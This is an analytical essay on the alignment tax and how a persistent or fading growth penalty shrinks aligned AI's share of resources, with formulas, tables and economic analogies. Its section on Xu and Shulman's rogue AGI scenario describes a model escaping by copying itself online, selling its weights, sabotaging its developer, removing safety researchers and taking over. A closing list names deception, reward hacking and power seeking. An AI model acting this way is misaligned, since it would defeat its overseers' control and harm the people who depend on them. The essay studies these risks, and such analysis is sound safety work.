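# How much resource share aligned AI loses when the alignment tax falls, holds steady or rises

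## Why a small cost of alignment could matter in the long run

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want, and unaligned if it pursues some other goal. To align a system, developers train it for this, test the result and sometimes restrict what the system may do. The resulting system can be slower, more expensive or less capable than one whose developers skipped those steps. This added expense and lost performance is called the alignment tax. It may be only a few per cent, which is a minor problem for a single product. But AI systems may come to control a great deal of money, machinery and energy, and use it to acquire more. If aligned systems' resources then grow a little more slowly than those of unaligned systems, year after year, their fraction of the total (their resource share) falls, even if nobody attacks them.

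### Keeping a 99% share

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from a simple case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If both sides grow at the same rate, the split stays at 99 to 1, and humans can expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving what they want. This conclusion depends on having a reason to expect equal growth.

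Christiano took his argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as large as the unaligned AI, and every group copies the AI's way of gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should expect as much influence as the AI. The AI should therefore expect 1% of the total influence, and the humans 99%.

Taylor proves only that a large majority can hold its proportional share, not that it can gain. Her proof assumes a fixed total to divide and rules that treat all players alike. The 99 groups need no special ability to coordinate, because each acts independently, but they do need to be able to copy the AI. Taylor saw that this could be difficult, because the best way to gain resources depends on a player's circumstances. The humans would have to copy the AI's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and she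 left open how they would do that.

Christiano called this premise the strategy-stealing assumption. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, it assumes that a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that its holders can decide later how to use it, because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption looks most plausible for the ordinary accumulation of resources, since an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one, and the only difference is who receives the profits.

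That picture assumes an aligned AI that is good at business. "Build a very capable AI and let it work for you" is itself a strategy, and Christiano thinks it is the one most likely to be hard to copy. In his example, all smart AIs inevitably want to fill the universe with paperclips, so building one helps only people who want paperclips. The alignment tax covers less extreme situations, where people can build an aligned AI but get a somewhat worse one for the same money. They can still copy the strategy, but less effectively. Christiano therefore wants alignment research to produce systems compatible with strategy-stealing. This is less demanding than a complete account of human values, but it still requires aligned systems to be competitive.

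An obedient AI can carry a low alignment tax on one of its owner's aims and a high one on another. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) describes an AI that does whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it, but is much better at making money for Google than at leaving the world in a good state. Pichai might give it a lot of power for the sake of the profits, or have to because rival companies use similar systems, and his other values would lose out over time.

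Christiano writes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, provided one then closely examines the ways it could fail. He lists eleven. Some involve threats: a 1% minority that does not mind destroying the world could threaten to do so unless it gets an even split, and a majority that does mind cannot make the same threat. Another involves saving: if the AI puts all its resources into influencing the future while humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with around 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority could perhaps reverse, for instance by taxing savers. He also notes that the assumption can be too pessimistic, because a large majority can often simply stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying its strategy.

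Slower growth differs from a threat or a one-time advantage because the loss keeps accumulating for as long as the gap in growth rates lasts.

### The alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in that forum's reference wiki, defines the tax as what developers must spend to make sure that a system is aligned, over and above what an unaligned one would have cost them. The word misleads slightly, since no government collects anything and much of the cost is not money: it includes developers' time, extra computing power ("compute") and lost performance. The entry marks out two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. The entry expects reality to fall somewhere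 between the two. (Some researchers think the tax can be negative, so that alignment makes a system more useful.)

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with the idea of an alignment tax and Christiano with spreading the term. Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017) expresses the tax as extra development time. It compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will typically take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

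He supports this mostly by analogy. Engineers who build a space probe that nobody can repair after launch do a lot of extra checking, and NASA has written nearly bug-free software at what he says is a hundred times the usual cost per line. These comparisons make a sizeable delay plausible, but they don't measure the delay for AI. The claim also concerns a single race to a finished system, so it doesn't cover whether a careful project that finishes two years late would then grow more slowly than its rival.

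Christiano discussed the alignment tax in a talk, "Current work in AI alignment", which the EA Forum's entry on the term dates to 3 April 2020. According to the forum entries, he distinguished two responses. One is to pay the tax, by persuading companies and governments to bear the extra cost or by helping them coordinate so that they bear it together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align, until the aligned version costs little enough that developers choose it anyway.

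Reducing the alignment tax directly narrows the gap in growth between aligned and unaligned AI, while paying it leaves the gap open unless every competitor pays. A tax that falls equally on all competitors doesn't change their relative shares of resources. An agreement among all AI developers could spread the tax equally among them, but it would not slow an unaligned AI that already controls its own resources and ignores the agreement.

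### Three kinds of cost

The term "alignment tax" covers several costs that behave differently over time. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, separated them in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. One example is a chatbot refusing to tell a nurse which dose of a medicine is dangerous. Leike proposes measuring the tax by the extra compute that the aligned model needs, while in use, to match the unaligned model. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but his definition seems to require counting only the three extra answers, which gives 30%.

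Development taxes are what a company spends to align a model: researchers' time, compute, and the wages of people who pick the better of two answers. InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and Leike roughly guesses that its development tax was 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. He adds that most of this spending does not depend on the model's size.

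The time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before a model can be sold. A company might finish a model's basic training in January but not sell it until April, because it spends the months between collecting ratings, training the model further and testing it. According to Leike, this process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and about three months once the company could reuse its data and code.

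AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same distinctions, but in terms of whether an aligned system can compete on performance, cost and date. It tentatively rates one approach, training state-of-the-art AIs to have human values, as very competitive on performance, fairly competitive on cost and not very competitive on date, differences that a single percentage for the alignment tax would hide.

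### From a tax to slower growth

These costs lead to a loss of resource share when they reduce how much a firm can reinvest. Suppose two firms each have resources worth 100, and one uses aligned AI while the other uses unaligned AI. Each produces output worth 20% of its resources a year and reinvests all it can as the output comes in. The unaligned firm grows at 20% a year. The aligned firm loses 5% of its output to safety, through extra compute, staff and refused orders, so it can reinvest only 19 units for every 20 that its rival reinvests from the same resources, and it grows at 19% a year.

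The 5% is the proportional tax, τ, and the one-percentage-point reduction in growth is the growth penalty, δ. If g is the unaligned growth rate, then δ = τg, which here is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 a year.

After ten years the unaligned firm has resources of about 739 and the aligned firm about 669, a gap of less than 10%, which bad luck or a poor product could easily explain. After 70 years the aligned firm is half the size of its rival. In Christiano's case, where the aligned side starts out 99 times as large, the same one-point penalty would erase the lead in about 460 years. That is a short time for a question about the universe's resources, though long by business standards. The calculation assumes that the penalty stays constant, and people disagree about whether it would.

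In a real market, the alignment tax determines the growth penalty less directly than in this example. A firm that pays for safety by cutting dividends rather than investment grows as fast as before. But customers can also magnify the effect of a small tax. Leike argues that being 10% more expensive than a competitor might be prohibitive in the long run, because companies that rent access to a language model can switch suppliers cheaply. He cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He calls this only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. If he is right about switching, the growth penalty can be much larger than the share of output that safety directly uses up.

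Whether an alignment tax recurs matters as much as its size, because the cumulative penalty Δ, the growth penalty added up over all the years, determines the aligned side's final share. A one-time loss, such as the output lost while discovering an alignment method that works for every later system, adds to Δ once. Refusals and extra compute add to it every year the system is in use. Leike saw a version of this problem in using AI systems to do alignment research for their successors. He argued that even a very high tax on that work could be affordable. If the research would cost 1% of a new system's development budget without the tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11%. But this holds only if the performance tax on each new generation is not much higher than on the one before. Otherwise the taxes compound across generations.

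The alignment tax in any one year is therefore a poor guide to the share of resources that aligned systems finally keep. They may lose almost none of their share to a 5% tax that soon disappears, while a 1% tax that never goes away can take nearly all of it if growth continues for long enough. Their final share depends on whether the tax shrinks fast enough and how much they lose in the meantime.

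## How the share depends on the summed penalty

The cumulative penalty determines the share of resources that aligned systems finally keep, and the calculation is easier with odds than with shares. The odds are aligned resources divided by unaligned resources, so a 99% share means odds of 99 and an even split means odds of 1.

### The odds formula

Suppose unaligned resources grow at a rate g and aligned resources at g − δ(t), where δ(t) is the growth penalty at time t. With continuous compounding, the natural logarithm of anything that grows at a rate r rises by r a year. So the logarithm of unaligned resources rises by g a year, and the logarithm of aligned resources rises by g − δ(t). The logarithm of the odds is the gap between these two logarithms, and it changes by (g − δ(t)) − g = −δ(t) a year. Adding up the changes from the start to time t gives

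ln odds(t) = ln odds(0) − Δ(t),

where Δ(t) is the cumulative penalty, the integral of δ from 0 to t.

The growth rate g has dropped out. It can be 2% a year or 200%, and it can jump around, because both sides rise and fall with it. (If the penalty is a fixed fraction of g, then faster growth means a larger δ, and g matters again by that route.)

Undoing the logarithm gives odds(t) = odds(0) × e^(−Δ(t)), and the share is s = odds/(1 + odds). A cumulative penalty Δ of 0.1 cuts the odds by about 10%, one of 0.69 halves them, and one of 2.3 cuts them to a tenth. If the aligned side starts with a lead of 99 to 1, the two sides are even when Δ reaches ln 99, or about 4.6. If Δ grows by one percentage point a year, this takes about 460 years, as in the earlier example.

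The order of the penalties does not affect the final odds. A one-point penalty for ten years lowers the odds as much as a ten-point penalty for one year.

The share changes less simply than the odds, falling at a rate of δ × s × (1 − s). A penalty of 5 points a year therefore lowers the aligned side's share by only about 0.05 points a year when it holds 99% of all resources, but by 1.25 points a year when it holds 50%. Because a dominant aligned side's share could barely change for decades while its odds shrank by 5% every year, the odds, or their logarithm, are the better thing to track.

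### Six paths from a 99% share

If the penalty is never negative, the cumulative penalty Δ never falls, so it either approaches a finite limit or grows without bound. If it approaches a limit, the odds settle at a positive value, odds(0) × e^(−Δ) with Δ at its limit. If it grows without bound, the odds and the share both fall toward zero. Aligned systems therefore keep some share permanently exactly when Δ has a finite limit.

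The table applies this to six paths. All start from a 99% share and a penalty of 5 percentage points a year, with continuous compounding. Parity is when the two sides have equal resources.

| Path of the penalty | Share after 100 years | Share after 200 years | Parity after | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 5 years | 98.6% | 98.6% | never | 98.6% |
| 5 points/(1 + t/5)² | 98.7% | 98.7% | never | 98.7% |
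| 5 points/(1 + t/5) | 97.9% | 97.5% | about 480 million years | 0 |
| Falls to a floor of 0.1 point | 98.4% | 98.3% | about 4,200 years | 0 |
| Constant | 40% | 0.45% | 92 years | 0 |
| Rises by 0.1 point a year | 0.45% | about 1 part in 100 billion | 58 years | 0 |

When the penalty halves every five years, the first five years add 0.18 to Δ, the next five add 0.09, and so on towards a total of 0.36. The odds fall by at most 30%, from 99 to 69, which lowers the share only from 99% to 98.6%. Nearly all of this loss comes in the first twenty years.

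With a constant penalty, Δ grows by 0.05 every year without limit. It reaches 5 after a century, by which time the aligned side's share has fallen below half, and 10 after two centuries. With a rising penalty, Δ reaches 10 in one century. The table shows a share of 0.45% in both cases because the path Δ took to 10 doesn't affect the result.

On the path with a floor, the part of the penalty above 0.1 percentage points a year halves every five years, so after a few decades only the floor is left. For two centuries, the aligned side's share stays within about a third of a percentage point of its share on the path where the penalty keeps halving toward zero. But the remaining penalty is constant and eliminates the lead after about 4,200 years. After 10,000 years, the aligned side has 0.3% of resources. Whether this matters depends on how long the two sides keep growing, but it doesn't matter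 for a company's planning.

If the penalty fades to zero and its sum is finite, aligned systems keep some share, but it may be small. A penalty that starts at δ₀ and halves every H years adds up to δ₀ × H/ln 2, so halving either the starting penalty or the halving time halves the total. If the penalty starts at 5 points and aligned systems start with a 99% share, they end with 73% when the halving time is 50 years, half when it is about 64 years, and 7% when it is 100 years.

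### Other starting shares, and a negative penalty

The same cumulative penalty costs aligned AI more of its share from an even split than from a large majority, as in Paul Christiano's example. The penalty that halves every five years cuts the odds by 30% in both cases. From an even split, the odds fall from 1 to 0.70 and the aligned share drops from 50% to 41%, a loss of nine points. In Christiano's example, the loss is less than half a point.

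If alignment makes systems more useful, the tax and δ are both negative, so the cumulative penalty falls below zero and the aligned side's odds rise. With a steady advantage of one point a year, an aligned side that starts at 50% has 73% after a century. If the advantage continues indefinitely, the unaligned share approaches zero, just as the aligned share does under a constant positive penalty. A temporary advantage gives a bounded gain. For example, an advantage that starts at 5 points a year and halves every five years raises the aligned share from 50% to 59%.

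The penalty can also become negative. Suppose it starts at 5 points and falls by half a point every year, reaching zero in year 10 and −5 points in year 20. Starting from an even split, the aligned side's share falls to 44% in year 10 and returns to 50% in year 20. The share stops falling when the penalty reaches zero, but recovering the loss takes another ten years of negative penalty.

### A penalty that fades too slowly

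The third path in the table, 5 points/(1 + t/5), is the borderline case. The penalty starts at 5 points and falls to 2.5 after 5 years, 1 after 20, 0.5 after 45 and 0.1 after 245. It approaches zero, but so slowly that its sum over time grows without limit, so the aligned systems' share also approaches zero.

Integrating the penalty gives Δ(t) = 0.25 × ln(1 + t/5), which grows slowly but without limit. Time can be divided into an endless series of stretches, from year 0 to 5, 5 to 15, 15 to 35, 35 to 75 and so on. Each stretch is twice as long as the one before it, but the penalty is half as large, so each adds the same amount to Δ, about 0.17, and cuts the odds by 16%.

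The odds after t years are 99/(1 + t/5)^(1/4). The aligned share is 94% after 10,000 years and 82% after a million years. It falls to 50% after about 480 million years, when 1 + t/5 equals 99⁴, or about 96 million, and the odds equal 1.

Squaring the denominator makes the summed penalty finite. With a penalty of 5 points/(1 + t/5)², each doubling of 1 + t/5 adds half as much to the sum as the one before, and the total is 0.25. The odds settle at 77 to 1 and the share at 98.7%. For a penalty of 5 points/(1 + t/5)^p, the sum is finite whenever p is greater than 1, and equals 0.25/(p − 1). At p = 1.1 the sum is 2.5 and the final share is 89%. At p = 1.01 the sum is 25 and the final share is about one part in a billion.

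The finite-sum test therefore separates paths by their outcome in the limit, which may not be the outcome people care about. Aligned systems keep 82% of resources for a million years on the borderline path, which fails the test, but are down to 7% within a thousand years if the penalty halves every century, even though that path passes. Working out their share after a definite period requires calculating Δ over that period.

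### Traders who learn too slowly

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) prove that a trader can lose everything even if his disadvantage fades away. They study the market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs until the others have no influence. In their model, one of several possible states occurs in every round, as when a coin lands heads or tails. Traders divide their wealth among assets, each of which pays out in only one state. Each round multiplies a trader's wealth by the fraction he put on the asset that paid out, divided by that asset's price.

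All traders face the same price, so it cancels when we compare two traders. If one puts 60% of her wealth on heads and another puts 50%, heads multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8. If the true probability of heads is 60%, the logarithm of this ratio rises by about 0.02 a round on average, so the second trader, whose belief is wrong, has a growth penalty of about two percentage points per round.

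Easley and colleagues measure each trader's performance by regret, which is how far the logarithm of his wealth falls below what it would have been under the best fixed division chosen with hindsight. The logarithm of the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's equals its starting value minus the first trader's extra regret. This is the odds formula with extra regret in place of Δ. It holds exactly at every date and does not depend on the total wealth in the market. By their first theorem, which corresponds to the finite-sum test, a trader survives if and only if his extra regret relative to every competitor stays bounded.

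A trader's long-run share of wealth depends on how his regret compares with his competitors'. Computer scientists regard a learning method as successful if its average regret per round goes to zero. Two traders in this market can both meet that standard, with regrets that grow only as the logarithm of time, and the one with the larger coefficient will still almost surely lose all his wealth. Similarly, a falling alignment tax is not enough to protect aligned AI's share if its rival's own penalty is falling faster.

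The borderline case arises among Bayesian learners, who start with a set of possible models of the world and shift their belief towards those that predict well. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that, other things being equal, markets favour Bayesians whose set includes the true model, and select among them by the size of that set. Their later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), explains that a trader who has to estimate more parameters also learns the truth, but a little more slowly, and that "this speed difference is enough for them to be driven out of the market."

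In Blume and Easley's formula, the gap between two such traders grows as (d/2) × ln t, where d is the number of extra parameters and t is the number of rounds. With one extra parameter, the disadvantage in round t is therefore about 1/(2t). The penalty in the borderline path, 0.25/(t + 5), has the same form. They add that the difference would not show up in an average over time. The gap divided by t goes to zero, so the two traders' average growth rates over a long history would look the same.

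The proof depends on conditions that an economy full of AI systems might not meet. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) write that market selection holds when markets are complete (traders can bet on every possible state), traders are equally patient and total consumption is bounded. It can fail when, for example, consumption grows too quickly. The odds formula doesn't require these conditions because it takes the two growth rates as given, but they matter for deciding which side grows more slowly.

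In the 2008 survey, a trader's long-run prospects depend on the accuracy of his beliefs and on his patience, meaning how much he values future consumption. A trader with wrong beliefs can outlast a better-informed one if he saves more. An aligned firm that pays for safety out of its dividends similarly gives up consumption to offset a disadvantage.

Blume and Easley also construct an incomplete market in which the trader with the less accurate belief wins. Two traders buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other believes it triples. Because no asset lets the well-informed trader bet against the optimist, the optimist's mistake only leads to more saving, which makes the optimist's wealth grow faster. This gap in growth again decides the outcome. From an even split at date 1, the well-informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls to about 2.5% by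 date 10, and then to zero.

Luck also affects real growth and could hide a slowly fading penalty altogether. It soon stops mattering for the Bayesian learners, because both traders converge on the same beliefs and place nearly the same bets. But aligned and unaligned firms would presumably keep having good and bad years separately. If chance moved their relative growth by 5 percentage points in a typical year, independently each year, it would typically move the log odds by about 1.6 over a thousand years, while the borderline penalty would add up to 1.3. A constant penalty of 5 points a year would add up to 50, which is too much for luck to offset.

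### The rogue hedge-fund employee

A large lead protects the aligned side less than its size suggests, because only its logarithm enters the formula. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) begins with a story in which a company named Alpha spends a trillion dollars to create Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Alice escapes by copying itself onto the internet, incurs no alignment tax, outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world. Xu and Shulman call some of the arguments in this story shaky. Alpha would start with between 100 and a million times as many resources as Alice, so the alignment tax would have to be very large for Alice to gain a substantial fraction of the world's resources.

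That is right over a decade but wrong over centuries. To close a 100-fold gap in ten years, Alice would need an advantage of 46 percentage points a year, and to close a millionfold gap, 138 points. An advantage of 5 points a year closes the 100-fold gap in 92 years and the millionfold gap in 276, so making Alpha's lead ten thousand times bigger only triples the time.

Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund who goes rogue with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. They write that even if unethical business practices gave the employee "a 2x higher yearly growth rate", catching up would take 13 years. That figure is correct if the employee's capital doubles relative to the fund's every year, since 13 doublings multiply it by about 8,000. Doubling at that rate corresponds to a penalty of 69 points a year for the fund, in the terms used here.

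A commenter on the post read "twice the growth rate" differently, with the fund earning 5% a year and the employee 10%, and estimated that catching up would take 189 years. That figure treats the employee's yearly gain on the fund as a full 5%. With annual compounding, the gain is a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 4.8%, and catching up takes about 198 years. With continuous compounding, it takes 184. These differences are small compared with the gap between 13 years and almost 200, which comes entirely from what "twice the growth rate" means.

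The same commenter pointed out that a fund can grow by attracting new investors as well as by earning returns on its existing capital, and that new money can make it grow much faster than doubling every year. The commenter suggested looking at how large index funds came to manage trillions of dollars with only small price advantages. Jan Leike's worry about customers who easily switch suppliers may therefore apply to investors too.

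### Theft, sabotage and what a rogue system carries with it

The odds formula assumes that each side owns a definite amount of resources and increases it by growing. It leaves out theft, sabotage, war and redistribution. These would appear as sudden jumps in the odds, which can be large compared with the effect of the penalties. If unaligned systems that control 1% of the world steal another 1%, the odds fall from 99 to 49. That is as large a drop as 14 years of a constant 5-point penalty would cause, and about twice as large as the drop over the whole path on which the penalty halves every five years. Redistribution can also help the aligned side. Confiscating half of the unaligned 1% would double the odds and undo about 14 years of the constant penalty.

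Some readers of Xu and Shulman rejected resources as the unit of measurement. Donald Hobson objected that their argument assumes that an agent has a well-defined amount of resources, that this amount can grow only slowly through reinvestment, and that the agent can withstand sabotage by much poorer opponents. He called this "blatantly untrue". He argued that money and materials can nominally belong to one party but end up serving another. Taking over the world might depend on being first to build self-replicating nanotechnology, which might require only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment. An AI without nuclear weapons might also persuade the people who have them to fire where it wants.

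Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and cited the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as evidence that a few people with certain advantages can take a great deal from many. He also argued that the alignment tax might not stay fixed while Alice grows. The copy of Alice still inside Alpha could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company, and perhaps no amount of money would make it work wholeheartedly. The escaped copy could raise the tax further by getting rid of important safety researchers, or cause a catastrophe that destroyed Alpha's lead.

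These objections are strongest against a calculation that projects company balance sheets forward. If a single message or invention can decide the outcome, the ratio of resources just beforehand does little to predict it. The conquistadors are weaker evidence about slow growth, since they won by seizing what others had, which the formula excludes. Kokotajlo's point about the tax is a stronger objection because it applies even without a war. If the unaligned side can influence δ, nobody can work out Δ from the cost of safety techniques alone.

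Xu and Shulman think the naive comparison understates the danger for a different reason. Most of a hedge fund's value lies in its ability to beat the market, which depends on its trading strategies as well as its money. An employee who knows the strategies may therefore leave with closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. In the formula, this changes the starting odds but not the penalty. The fund is now 10 times as large as the employee instead of 10,000 times. This cuts the logarithm of the gap to a quarter, so the times to catch up also fall to a quarter, from 13 years to about 3, or from 198 to about 50.

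Alice is in the employee's position, because the escaped copy has the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Xu and Shulman imagine that it offers them to a competitor, Beta. They assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times the trillion dollars it cost to train, that competition halves the available profits, and that Beta expects to win 10–50% of the market. They estimate that the weights would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The low figure follows from these assumptions, but the high one seems to leave out the halving, which would reduce it to $750 billion. Customers' loyalty to Alpha, their distrust of a rogue AI and laws against pirated software could all reduce what Beta would pay.

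Their more general argument is that investors who see AGI coming will bid up the price of computers and researchers until training a model returns perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. A model powerful enough to take over the world would then come from an industry that already made up a moderate part of the world's wealth, and the model's weights would be worth a good part of that industry. They allow that for a less powerful model, the weights' value depends on how far investors can overcome uncertainty and raise the huge sums needed in advance.

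Another commenter doubted that competition would only halve the profits, since two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the cost of production. Someone looked briefly for data on this and found none. If the objection is right, the weights may be worth much less to Beta than estimated. But a tenfold cut in Alice's starting wealth delays parity by only 46 years if the growth penalty stays at 5 points.

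## The view that the tax falls as safety techniques mature

In the most hopeful account of the growth penalty, people put a lot of resources into safety while they are learning how to do it, but few afterwards, because they can reuse what they learned. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, worked out a version of this view in 2024.

### Safety tax functions

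Cotton-Barratt noticed that people discuss AI safety in two ways that seem to conflict. Some talk about solving the alignment problem, as if the spending could stop once someone found the solution. Others talk about paying a safety tax (his term for the alignment tax), as if a fixed fraction of resources had to go into safety forever. He treats both as special cases of a curve that shows how much safety investment a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability.

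The curve flattens for problems that can be solved once and keeps climbing for ongoing ones. Fire-resistant materials stop buildings from burning down, and they work just as well in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. Computer security is an ongoing problem because each advance in computing gives attackers new openings. Most problems are a mix of the two, and even in computer security, a particular flaw can often be fixed completely.

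He measures capability and safety by the money or researchers' time spent to reach them, so that he can divide one by the other. If developers have spent $100 billion on capability and need to have spent $10 billion on safety, the tax is 10%. He calls the curve of this ratio against capability a safety tax function. He expects it to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm, then rise to a peak and settle at a long-run level. It reaches that level at technological maturity, when people have nothing important left to discover about making the technology more capable or safer. The only safety work left then is making each system safe by the best known methods. Before maturity, developers also have to do the research that finds those methods, so the peak is usually higher than the long-run level, though it need not be if people finish the safety research before they finish making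 the technology efficient.

Cotton-Barratt is most concerned about how high the tax peaks, because developers have to coordinate to bear it. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to bear, while having to spend a thousand times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination. He guesses that the tax's long-run level matters least of the features he lists. That level matters much more for resource shares, because it determines whether the penalty ever stops accumulating.

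### Why the peak might come in the middle

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to be highest when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, and low before and after. He counts only the safety work needed to avoid an existential catastrophe. AI systems about as good as humans at research and strategy have few ways to cause one. They would struggle to build an independent base of power, to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, or to steer an existing laboratory whose staff were watching for this.

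His case for a low tax at strong superintelligence starts from his view that there is surely some way to structure a mind so that it does a lot of useful and safe thinking. The first such minds may need many safety features and a lot of oversight. As researchers get better at recognising safe thinking and understanding what prompts unsafe thinking, they should find designs that think safely by construction and need little checking.

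He also expects most of the work to be done by then. If there is a useful general theory of how to align smarter systems, moderately superintelligent AI will probably have worked out much of it before anyone builds a strong superintelligence. Researchers would then only have to learn the particulars of each new system. They would also have had plenty of practice, because moderately superintelligent systems are dangerous enough to require it. A new kind of AI could make some methods obsolete, but he thinks the general lessons would still apply.

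The middle period is dangerous because AI may automate some kinds of research long before others. Until AI surpasses humans, automation advances at human speed and no field can get far ahead. A strong superintelligence could probably automate any field people chose. In between, AI might be superhuman at capability research but not at safety research. The reverse is possible, but Cotton-Barratt gives reasons to expect capability research to be automated first. Its progress is easier to score automatically, and safety research may require philosophical competence to recognise which directions are safer. He suspects that a system with a deep enough understanding of safety could rely on its own judgement instead of simple scores.

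Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. The argument from what is possible seems weaker than the argument from accumulated knowledge. Even if a mind can be safe by construction, it may be slower or more expensive than the best mind built without that constraint, and that difference is the long-run alignment tax. The argument from accumulated knowledge requires only that methods stay useful once discovered, as they have in much of engineering. But it explains falling research costs better than it explains the cost of running a safe system.

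### From a ratio of investments to a growth penalty

Cotton-Barratt's ratio compares everything spent so far, while the growth penalty δ(t) depends on what aligned actors give up in a particular year. The two can differ a lot, as in this invented example, where spending on capability doubles from each row to the next.

| Total spent on capability | Total spent on safety | Cotton-Barratt's ratio | Safety spending per unit of capability spending since the last row |
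|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | – |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 9% |
| 400 | 40 | 10% | 15% |
| 800 | 60 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 1,600 | 64 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 3,200 | 72 | 2.25% | 0.5% |

Because the ratio covers all spending to date, it understates the current burden while it is rising and overstates it while it is falling. By the fifth row, the developer is paying only 0.5% for safety, but the ratio is still 4% because it includes the expensive early research. If T(C) is the ratio at capability spending C, then total safety spending is T × C, and the safety cost of the next unit of capability spending is m = T + C × dT/dC.

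An aligned actor that spends m units on safety for every unit it spends on capability puts m/(1 + m) of its budget into safety. If the whole budget would otherwise have gone into growth, this fraction is the proportional tax τ, and δ = τg as before. Calculating δ for a particular year also requires knowing when AI reaches each level of capability, because Cotton-Barratt's curve doesn't include dates.

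The growth penalty is also a difference between aligned and unaligned AI, while Cotton-Barratt's curve describes what it takes to avert the danger. An unaligned AI that builds a stronger successor must make sure the successor shares its goals, so it may bear part of the tax too. Aligned developers might spend less than the curve requires and accept the danger. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk and thinks these curves may lie far apart for AI, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

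The simplest assumptions are that the unaligned side bears no alignment tax and that each row of the table is one doubling of its resources. The three high-tax doublings then add 0.18 to the cumulative penalty. An aligned side that starts with 99% of resources ends that period with 98.8%, and each later doubling adds only 0.003 to the penalty. At that rate, the unaligned side would need almost 1,300 more doublings to catch up, and growth would presumably run out of matter and energy long before then. So if the tax's peak is moderate and short, this view implies a very small loss.

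The penalty in the example never reaches zero, though, and Cotton-Barratt's own account suggests that a real one might not either. One of his examples of a once-and-done problem is noise that corrupts a signal, which engineers solved with error-correcting codes. These codes add extra bits to each message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits arrive wrong. Nobody has to solve the problem again, but every message is slightly longer. He points out that this permanently reduces efficiency a little, and he thinks most problems are like this.

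If alignment permanently reduces output by even a small fraction, aligned AI will keep growing more slowly than unaligned AI, and its loss of resource share is bounded only if growth eventually ends. For example, if alignment reduced output by 0.1% forever and unaligned resources grew by 20% a year, the aligned side's 99-to-1 lead in resources would disappear after about 23,000 years. The growth penalty can fall to zero only if the best safe design eventually becomes as efficient as the best unsafe one.

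### Safety research by AI

Better AI can do research on AI, whereas better solar panels don't help anyone do research on solar panels. Cotton-Barratt argues that this makes the alignment tax unusually changeable. The required tax falls if AI automates safety research faster than capability research, and rises if it automates capability research faster.

Researchers working with the AI company Anthropic have begun to automate some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents built by Wen, Qiu and colleagues outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

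A larger test came in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. The ten were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a disguised harmful request
- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output
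- power seeking
- deception, or saying under pressure what the model knows to be false
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

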